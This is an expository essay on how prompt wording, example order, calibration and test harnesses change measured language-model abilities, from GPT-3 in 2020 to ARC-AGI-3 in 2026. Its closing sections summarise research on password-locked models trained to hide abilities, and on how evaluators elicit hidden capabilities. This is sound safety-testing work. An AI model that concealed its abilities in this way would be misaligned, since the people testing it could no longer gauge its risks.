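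Finding that threshold took labelled reviews. To do without them, Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt and replaced the new review with "N/A", which has no sentiment. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. Their correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for such an empty input and picks the largest result:

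$$\text{answer}=\arg\max_i \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{empty}}}$$

If a real review gets 60% Positive and 40% Negative, dividing gives $0.60/0.618\approx 0.97$ for Positive and $0.40/0.382\approx 1.05$ for Negative, so the corrected answer is Negative. OpenAI had used a similar correction on three datasets but left out the solved examples. Zhao and colleagues kept them in place, which also corrected for the bias that the examples introduce.

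The table shows davinci's average accuracy before and after calibration.

| Task | No examples, before | No examples, after | 4 examples, before | 4 examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| Kinds of question (TREC) | 47.4% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
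| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

Calibration helped most when the prompt contained no examples. On news topics with four examples, it also reduced the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews with one example, every dummy text the researchers tried improved accuracy, from 66.5% without calibration to between 69.1% and 79.4% with it. They settled on a combination of "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string, which scored 79.0%.

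Calibration does not remove the effect of example order. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the largest GPT-2 model with two examples, accuracy rose greatly but still varied widely between prompts. They also compared the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative examples, and no pattern worked well for every model. If recency bias worked the same way in all the models, at least one pattern should have done so. They did confirm that with most bad prompts, the model gave nearly every review the same label.

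This suggested a way to choose an order without labelled data. Lu and colleagues had the model write new reviews, threw away the labels it gave them, and kept the orders under which it divided these reviews most evenly among the labels. Averaged over eleven tasks and all model sizes, this and a related measure raised accuracy by 13% relative to the average order. Because the method favours even predictions, it suits tests with roughly equal classes and might mislead where most of the right answers are the same. It also helped less on davinci, where the related measure changed the score by less than two points on ten of the eleven tasks.

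### Choosing similar examples

OpenAI had drawn its solved examples at random. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) first did the same for film reviews, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets. They then chose examples separately for each test question. A smaller language model turned every question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program put the solved questions with the closest numbers into GPT-3's prompt.

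On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 scored 28.6% with 64 random examples in the prompt and 41.6% with the 64 most similar ones. On Web Questions, the score rose from 41.0% to 50.2%. On a task that involved describing a table's data in sentences, BLEU rose from 28.4 to 40.3. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the best version of the method improved the score by only 3.2 points, and one version did slightly worse than random examples.

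Similar examples can help in two ways. They can clarify what kind of answer is wanted, as task location would predict. When the prompt for "Where did the Dewey decimal system come from?" contained random examples, GPT-3 named the Library of Congress, as though the question asked for a place. When it contained similar examples, about where the alphabet and the name Jack Russell came from, GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey". Similar examples can also supply the fact itself. For a question about which garden the Mughal Gardens in Delhi imitate, one of the retrieved examples was nearly the same question, with an answer about the Persian style, and GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens".

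Copying answers cannot explain all of the gain. When Liu and colleagues returned the answer to the most similar solved question without using GPT-3, they got 24.0% on Natural Questions. Still, GPT-3's score of 41.6% relied on an archive of 79,000 solved questions, and larger archives gave higher scores. A hobbyist trying out a new idea does not have the kind of archive that a company builds up over years of answering customer emails.

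The order of these examples hardly mattered. Five orders on Natural Questions scored between 41.6% and 42.8%. The large effects of order appeared when the model chose between a few labels after seeing a few examples, where a preference for the last label reduces accuracy most.

### Twenty templates for each task

In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) varied the wording of prompts, which the studies described so far mostly kept the same. They wrote 20 templates by hand for each of eight tasks. A template is the fixed text around each question, such as a quiz heading, a dialogue between friends or a piece of Python code. Some templates also included solved examples. They ran every template on 500 questions and scored the first token of the answer.

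The paper lists the templates in order of accuracy. The table gives the best, median and worst accuracy for six of the tasks. The median is halfway between the accuracies of the tenth and eleventh templates.

| Task | Best | Median | Worst | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD, one-word answers) | 82.0% | 68.5% | 30.2% | about 0% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 78.2% | 47.2% | 29.6% | about 0% |
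| Missing word in a short story (ROCStories) | 53.8% | 22.1% | 3.6% | about 0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.4% | 83.3% | 45.0% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 43.8% | 50% |
| Cause or effect of an event (COPA) | 78.2% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 50% |

The unnamed model in the list is almost certainly davinci, since its best COPA score matches the paper's score for the largest model.

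Before the test, Sorensen and colleagues tried each template on a few questions and replaced any that did not lead the model to the expected kind of answer, so even the worst templates were not obviously broken. One film-review template, with a question about whether the sentiment was "negative or positive", scored 85.2%. The same template with those two words swapped scored 62.8%. On SQuAD, the worst template presented the text as an answer key, much as OpenAI had done for some of its own reading tasks.

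In COPA, the model reads about an event and picks the more plausible cause or effect from two options. Eighteen of the 20 templates scored between 49.6% and 62.8%, so a person who tried a single sensible prompt would probably have wrongly concluded that GPT-3 could barely do the task. The other two, which both contained three solved examples, scored above 75%. OpenAI had reported 92.0% with its own few-shot format.

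Testing 20 templates can still miss an ability the model has. On Word-in-Context, the test of word senses, the best template scored 54%. If all 20 templates produced independent random guesses on 500 questions, the best would score about 54% on average. Brockman had already reached 69.3% on this task by splitting it into three requests. Testing different wordings of a single request would not have found this method.

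Sorensen and colleagues wanted to pick a good template without knowing any right answers. They used mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer depends on the question:

$$I = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the model's answer before seeing the question, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the model assigns a 90% probability to Positive for every review under a given template, the mutual information is zero, because the answer doesn't depend on the review. If it assigns 90% to Positive for half of the reviews and 90% to Negative for the other half, the mutual information is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits.

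On davinci, the template with the most mutual information closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the mean accuracy and the best accuracy, and it was the best template for three of the eight tasks. The method can fail if a template makes the model confident and wrong. It also chooses only among templates that somebody has written.

Templates chosen on one model usually also worked better than average on the others. Good wording evidently carries over between models, but a good order of examples does not. This supports users' habit of sharing prompts, at least for the wording.

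### Prompts chosen with few labelled examples

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object to calling a result "few-shot" when a researcher has tried, say, 20 prompts on hundreds of labelled questions and reported the best. Choosing the prompt this way uses far more than a few examples. They cite Brown and colleagues, who had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve GPT-3's validation accuracy. They argue that anyone with that many labelled questions could have trained a model on them, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same amount of data.

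To measure the overestimate, Perez and colleagues gave the tester only five labelled examples, to use both in the prompt and for choosing the prompt. The task was LAMA, in which the model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". LAMA covers 41 relations, and they had about 12 candidate prompts for each. One of their two selection methods was cross-validation. For each candidate prompt, they removed one of the five examples, put the other four into the prompt, recorded the probability the model gave to the missing answer, and repeated this for each example. They then chose the prompt with the best total. They averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples so that the choice would not depend on a lucky order.

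Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With davinci, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

The risk of a bad choice was also considerable. For most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Across all sizes, selection had roughly a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. With davinci, it lowered accuracy by about 40% in one case out of twenty. In a separate test of ADAPET, a method that trains a model on a few examples, choosing the training settings using only those examples lowered performance by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

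Some of the 5 to 7 points may be luck. Perez and colleagues estimated each prompt's accuracy on 120 questions and appear to have used the same figures to pick the best prompt. If so, the best-scoring of a dozen equally good prompts would look better than the average one by chance. Even so, the low rate of picking the best prompt shows that five examples give a tester little basis for choosing a wording.

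The objection concerns a different question from the one that interested most API users. Branwen and Brockman wanted to know whether GPT-3 could do a task under some prompt. For that purpose, the number of labelled questions used in the search does not matter, provided that the final prompt is then tested on new ones. Perez and colleagues asked what accuracy a person with five examples should expect. That person should expect about the accuracy of an average prompt, which on COPA was close to guessing. The accuracy of the final prompt and that of an average prompt both correctly describe GPT-3, and readers can easily mistake a single benchmark score for either.

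Sorensen and colleagues' results somewhat improve such a person's position. Mutual information picked far better templates than random choice with as few as two unlabelled questions, which are usually easy to get. With so few questions, it also did better on average than choosing by accuracy on the same questions with their labels. Much of the loss that Perez and colleagues measured may therefore come from relying on a handful of right answers and ignoring the useful evidence about the prompt in the model's own probabilities.

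### Whether examples teach or point

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct answers by replacing those answers with random ones. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy fell only slightly, for GPT-3 as well as for smaller models. It fell further when they left the examples out. The examples with random answers still showed the model what the texts looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out, and that seems to have been most of what the model needed for these tasks.

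This strongly supports task location, because nobody could learn to recognise a positive review from randomly labelled reviews. The model must already have had this ability, and the examples prompted it to use it.

For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another, some of them deliberately irrelevant or misleading. Models often learned the task from a few examples just as quickly with the bad instructions as with the good ones. This casts doubt on the idea that a task description works because the model follows its meaning. Results varied enough between templates to show that wording can matter a great deal, but a person reading two prompts may not be able to tell which will work. In most of their tests, Webson and Pavlick also trained the models further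 on the examples, so the instructions mattered less than they do in a prompt for GPT-3.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) offers a theory of why pointing works. A web page usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model trained to predict the next token does better if it infers the kind of document from the text so far. The model infers the pattern shared by solved examples in the same way. This is close to the formula in which GPT-3 first infers the task and then does it.

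The paper tests the theory on GPT-3. Under the theory, longer examples should give the model more evidence about the kind of text, even if they contain no more solved questions. With LAMBADA passages, five long examples gave higher accuracy than five short ones, closing about 56% of the gap between five short examples and ten. Repeating the five short examples made the prompt longer but did not help, so length alone does not explain the gain. The result fits the theory but does not rule out learning, because a long passage also gives the model more practice in following a story to its last word.

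Later evidence limits what task location can explain. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt's examples, marking positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary labels. Large models followed the reversed examples, and their accuracy against the true labels fell well below 50%. Large models could also use labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". They must have learned this pairing from the prompt, since nothing in training links positive reviews to "foo".

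The results of the two label experiments are compatible. Random labels follow no consistent rule, so a model loses little accuracy by ignoring them and using the ordinary meaning of "positive". When the labels are reversed consistently, a sufficiently large model learns the reversal.

The task location hypothesis can be tested only if some rules that a prompt can convey don't count as tasks the model already knew. Otherwise, even labelling reviews backwards is just another task the model has located, and no experiment could show learning. The hypothesis is more useful when limited to tasks that are common in the training data and whose answers have their usual names. For those tasks, examples mainly tell the model which task to do. Examples teach the model something when they contain new labels, an invented notation such as Jordan Singer's, or a fact that the answer needs. Neither explanation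 covers the biases that Zhao and colleagues described, in which the examples also change how often the model gives each answer regardless of the question.

### Prompt sensitivity in later models

Later models had the same problem. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found differences of up to 76 points in the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Typical differences were smaller.

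*Order Matters* (November 2025) examines whether the choice of examples or their order has more effect. It reports that good examples often give weak results in a bad order, and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find. Lu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2021.

The GPT-3 percentages do not apply directly to the assistants of 2026. Developers have trained these assistants to follow instructions, so a plain request is much less likely to produce the wrong kind of text. Most users also give no examples, so example order does not affect their results. Testers who use a few-shot format still have to check how much their results depend on the format.

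Models can now do part of the search. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had a language model propose instructions for a task from a few solved examples, then scored the proposals and kept the best. On most tasks they tried, the chosen instruction did at least as well as a human-written one. The method scores proposals on labelled examples, so Perez and colleagues' objection applies to it too. A fair comparison would give the human writer the same examples and number of attempts.

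## What users found that a benchmark suite misses

The controlled studies compared prompts on film reviews and factual questions, which already had datasets with a right answer for every item. API users in 2020 mostly tried tasks that had no dataset or agreed scoring rule. This let them find abilities that OpenAI's tests didn't cover, but it meant most of their results had no success rate.

### What users added

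OpenAI had to choose its tasks before testing GPT-3, but users could try whatever occurred to them. This included tasks no one would have put in a benchmark, such as turning English into the notation Jordan Singer had made up for Figma designs.

Users also worked much longer on single tasks than OpenAI's researchers, who had dozens of datasets to get through. Matt Brockman, for example, cared enough about Word-in-Context to write a three-step procedure for it. A larger team at OpenAI might not have done the same, because a paper with dozens of scores gains little from another week spent on the worst of them.

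Some prompts depended on the user's knowledge of a genre or trade. Branwen knew what a good Navy Seal parody sounds like, which helped him choose examples and recognise a successful output. A researcher who draws examples at random from a training set doesn't need this knowledge, but can only work on tasks that already have one.

Users read individual failures, too. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the completions behind a low translation score and found that GPT-3 had often written more French instead of translating. OpenAI's researchers did the same when their news prompts produced tweets. But nobody can read every completion in a suite with tens of thousands of questions.

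Prompts that worked spread within days, as when Singer's plugin followed Shameem's page generator. Everyone who copied a prompt ran a small test of it on a new case. The posted results favored successes, because people had more reason to post a copied prompt that worked than one that didn't.

A developer can pay people to read a model's failed outputs or to spend longer on a task. Paying people to find tasks that a benchmark suite leaves out is harder, because the developer would have to know which trades and hobbies to recruit from.

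### What people asked the models to do

The best figures on how people used the API come from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The researchers collected prompts that people had typed into the Playground, and contractors sorted them by type.

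| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming account for about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering for about 18%. The GPT-3 paper, by contrast, mostly used tests with a right answer or a reference text, and news articles were the only open-ended writing it tested on readers.

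Ouyang and colleagues conclude that public language datasets do not reflect how people use their models. They say this is because dataset makers prefer tasks that a program can score and find it hard to collect inputs as varied as those of real users.

The InstructGPT researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two big collections of public datasets with instructions added. On prompts from the API, the resulting models did about as well as plain GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model's in 79%. This is some evidence that training on a wide range of public tasks carried over only partly to what customers wanted. However, the comparison favours InstructGPT, which had learned from prompts of the same kind.

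The table is an imperfect guide to the summer of 2020. People wrote these prompts later, for early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts per user and excluded everything that finished applications sent to the API. A company whose application had GPT-3 classify thousands of emails a day would not appear in the table, so the true share of classification may have been much higher.

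Users of the original GPT-3 rarely wrote plain instructions, because a base model often doesn't follow them. OpenAI therefore had contractors write the first prompts used to train GPT-3's successor. The contractors based some of these prompts on uses that people had described when they joined the API's waiting list.

### Abilities that nobody has asked for

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues drew a general argument from the experience with GPT-3. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and included Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper.

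Their argument starts from the fact that developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they make the model larger, but cannot predict individual abilities this way. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the largest got 80%. Since a language model accepts any text as input, testers can try only a tiny part of what people might ask. An ability may therefore stay unknown until somebody happens to write a prompt that calls for it, even after the model's release.

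One of their examples is AI Dungeon, which they describe as a back door to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. That is an overstatement, given the limits the game's designer had listed. But players did get the fantasy game to produce text about any subject they liked, which neither OpenAI nor Latitude had intended.

In their own experiment, the researchers had language models predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. They deliberately chose a task that no one should use a language model for. They used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and prompts from an earlier study in which ordinary people had made the same predictions. With a few examples in the prompt, their largest model (52 billion parameters) was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score made for this purpose.

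The model also had a similar racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. The language model's ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when the prompt included it.

An accuracy of 63% is poor, and it only matches that of a weak tool. The experiment still supports the argument, because no one had trained the model for this task and no ordinary benchmark would have included it. Word-in-Context was on OpenAI's list but needed an unusual prompt. Here a plain description of the defendant and a few examples were enough, and the ability had gone unnoticed only because no one had tested for it. Finding it required testing more tasks rather than improving the prompts for existing ones.

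### Missing counts and controls

Most users reported successes but not the number of failures, so nobody knows how many descriptions Shameem's generator turned into broken pages. Few users set aside questions for a final test, and even Brockman probably did not.

Users rarely ran controls and often changed several parts of a prompt at once, as Branwen did for his Hemingway parody. Their posts often left out the temperature or the number of retries.

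Users could have fixed most of this with little effort, as Sabeti's test of four story prompts showed. But they couldn't keep the model from changing, because it ran on OpenAI's computers.

### The retired engines

OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI shut down the instruction-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 the same day. In a forum thread titled *Old models are already gone*, a user complained of losing GPT-3 while still needing it to test documentation.

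An old program that asked for davinci might have kept working, because OpenAI had announced that the four old model names would switch automatically to two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Someone who reran a 2020 script could therefore get a completion from a different model without noticing. OpenAI scheduled the two replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

Outsiders can no longer repeat any of the 2020 results on the original engines, including OpenAI's own benchmark scores and Branwen's poems. EleutherAI did confirm a few of the scores while the engines were running. Anyone can still regrade published completions, such as the 157 from Marcus and Davis. Researchers can also try the old prompts on open base models such as GPT-J or BLOOM. That would test whether a prompt helps base models in general, but a failure would be only weak evidence about davinci.

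Benchmarks are somewhat more useful than users' prompts for comparing a new model with one that is no longer available. The questions in LAMBADA and Word-in-Context still exist, so a new model's score can be compared with the old model's, but poems have no similar measure.

Testers today have the same trouble with withdrawn models. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

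### Longer lists and deeper searches

In 2021, to cover tasks that other benchmarks left out, researchers at Google and elsewhere let anyone submit tasks through GitHub to a benchmark called BIG-bench. It grew to more than 200 tasks from more than 400 contributors. Contributors still had to write each task in a form that a program could run and score, so the project collected many more tasks but did not reproduce the long search for a good prompt that users had made for their favourite tasks.

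METR (2024) published example elicitation guidelines for people who test models for dangerous abilities. One reason METR gives for searching hard for ways to draw out a model's abilities is that users may try many different approaches to get more out of the model once a company releases it widely. GPT-3 users had already done this in the summer of 2020.

METR's procedure uses two separate sets of tasks. On the development set, testers read the failures and improve the prompts, tools and training as much as they like. They then run the result on the test set and sort the remaining failures into three groups:

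- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work for almost any task. A bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have put its answer in the wrong format.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one kind of task that could cause trouble on another.

Testers may repair spurious failures, even on the test set, or count them as successes. They have to leave real failures as they are. They can either repair tradeoffs during the test or try to fix them beforehand on the development set.

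These terms help clarify several disputes from 2020. GPT-3's 0% score on Word-in-Context without examples was almost certainly spurious. The "yo be real" prompt was a tradeoff, because it made GPT-3 reject nonsense but also some sensible questions. METR treats a failure caused by missing advice as spurious only if the same advice would help on tasks generally. If the model needs a hint for one particular task, the failure is real. Under that rule, many of the prompts users wrote in 2020 would count as help from the user.

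Counting a repaired failure as a success can inflate a score. An inflated score is the safer mistake in a test of dangerous abilities, but it would be unfair in a comparison between two companies' models. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested experimentally whether the three groups behave differently.

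The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has drawn up its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The paper describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The checklist asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test questions from leaking into the development work. Researchers must also report experiments that did not help, which hardly anyone did in 2020, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

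AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different people could do with a model. A novice with a chat window and an expert who can build tools around the model will get different results, so a single score cannot describe the risk from both. API users in 2020 varied just as much in skill, but no one recorded it alongside their results.

### One model with two harnesses

The same question of how much of a score is due to the model came up in September 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

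To play, a model needs a harness, a program that runs it through the test. The harness determines the wording of the prompt and any other text the model receives before each move, what happens to the text it has already written, and which tools it can use.

In July, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees report that they read the model's attempts and found that the official harness deleted its private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

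They changed both settings. Their harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the text with a summary when it grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games outside the public set. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

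| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

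The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results for each harness and come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. The score depended heavily on effort with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, though scores that close to 100% leave little room for differences.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize will now publish both results, with labels.

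Those labels matter because people had already mixed up the figures. OpenAI gave 99.9% in its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's.

### How a harness differs from a prompt

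OpenAI's employees found the problem the way API users had found theirs in 2020, by reading individual failures and asking what the model had received. The closest early parallel is Zachary Robertson's addition experiment, in which he carried the running total from one session of AI Dungeon to another because the model could not. But Robertson decided by hand what to pass on, whereas a harness applies a fixed rule to every game and so cannot supply the answer to a particular one.

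Better wording alone could not have restored the deleted reasoning in ARC-AGI-3. In 2020, a reader with the prompt and settings could see the model's entire input. With the Provider Adapter, the model reuses reasoning that OpenAI does not reveal, so ARC Prize can measure the effect of that reasoning but cannot read it. A hobbyist is also unlikely to check the result, since each full run cost at least $17,000.

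OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a better harness, and in its post it recommends its own interface to customers. The post also covers only the public games. ARC Prize's run on other games is stronger evidence, because the foundation does not sell the model and designed the less favourable harness itself.

### How much a better prompt still adds

Many prompts from 2020 were written to get behavior that developers have since trained into their models. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 of the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. Since 50% would mean no preference, the prompt closed two-fifths of the gap by this rough measure. Contractors even preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3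 billion parameters to that of plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

That test used a general few-shot prompt. Users like Branwen wrote a new prompt for each task and kept revising it, which might have closed more of the gap. But the researchers also compared the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed. For ordinary use, the extra training improved results more than the prompts people were writing did.

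Instruction training did not remove every weakness that users had found. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several possible reasons, much as GPT-3 had given a number when Kevin Lacker asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. In their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI printed GPT-3's answer to the sock question beside InstructGPT's. They warned that such samples do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability because no prompt had put it into a question-answering mode, an objection users had already made.

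Tests of agents, models that act through tools over many steps, also suggest that training matters more than prompts. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on moderately easy agent tasks. OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 after the initial phase raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts, tools and the amount of computation had a smaller effect.

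METR (2026) later tested elaborate prompts directly by comparing its own harnesses with two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex (the coding agent of 2025). Their developers had tuned them for their own models and given them much longer instructions than METR's plain ones. METR compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. To see whether a difference could be luck, it recalculated the result on many random resamples of the data. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simplest harness in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

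METR tested one obvious objection by giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code, and the preliminary result barely changed. It also found an old problem in its scoring, which had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. The commercial harnesses may do better in normal use, where a person often checks the work. GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by writing a report that offered further help, even though there was no user.

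Other evidence points to larger gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some changes made after training improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. AISI cites the same range, but it covers a variety of methods and doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

These results suggest that changes in wording matter less now than they did for a base model, but that what the model can see and remember can still matter a great deal. METR's plain harnesses probably already gave the models what they needed for its tasks, so longer instructions could add little. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, however, withheld something OpenAI had trained its models to rely on.

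### Claims that a model cannot do something

A tester who reports that a model failed now has to describe the harness as well as the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% partly because the harness deleted its reasoning, but the score could easily have been taken as evidence that the model couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. With its reasoning restored, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

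Testers can also check how good their search is by trying it on models known to have a hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Someone without the password is very unlikely to find the locked ability by rewording the prompt. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the ability itself. When testers could judge answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked too, though less reliably.

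These experiments weaken any claim that a model can't do a task when the only evidence is failed prompts. The claim is more convincing if a little fine-tuning also fails, but it is still not certain, because researchers hid these abilities on purpose and natural failures may behave differently. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds some ordinary reasons why fine-tuning might fail. The model may do a task best by a method unlike a human's, so copying human demonstrations would hold it back. It may also need more examples than the testers have.

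In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to beat their test score by much. Ideally, another team then tries to beat it. If OpenAI had made that declaration about Word-in-Context in May 2020, it would have been wrong, but its researchers had no way of knowing this before Brockman and others got access to GPT-3.

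Outside testers cannot always make such a declaration from their own evidence alone. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that further development along current trends would pose low risk. METR based this finding partly on its own tests and the model's reasoning, and partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, expected abilities and elicitation.
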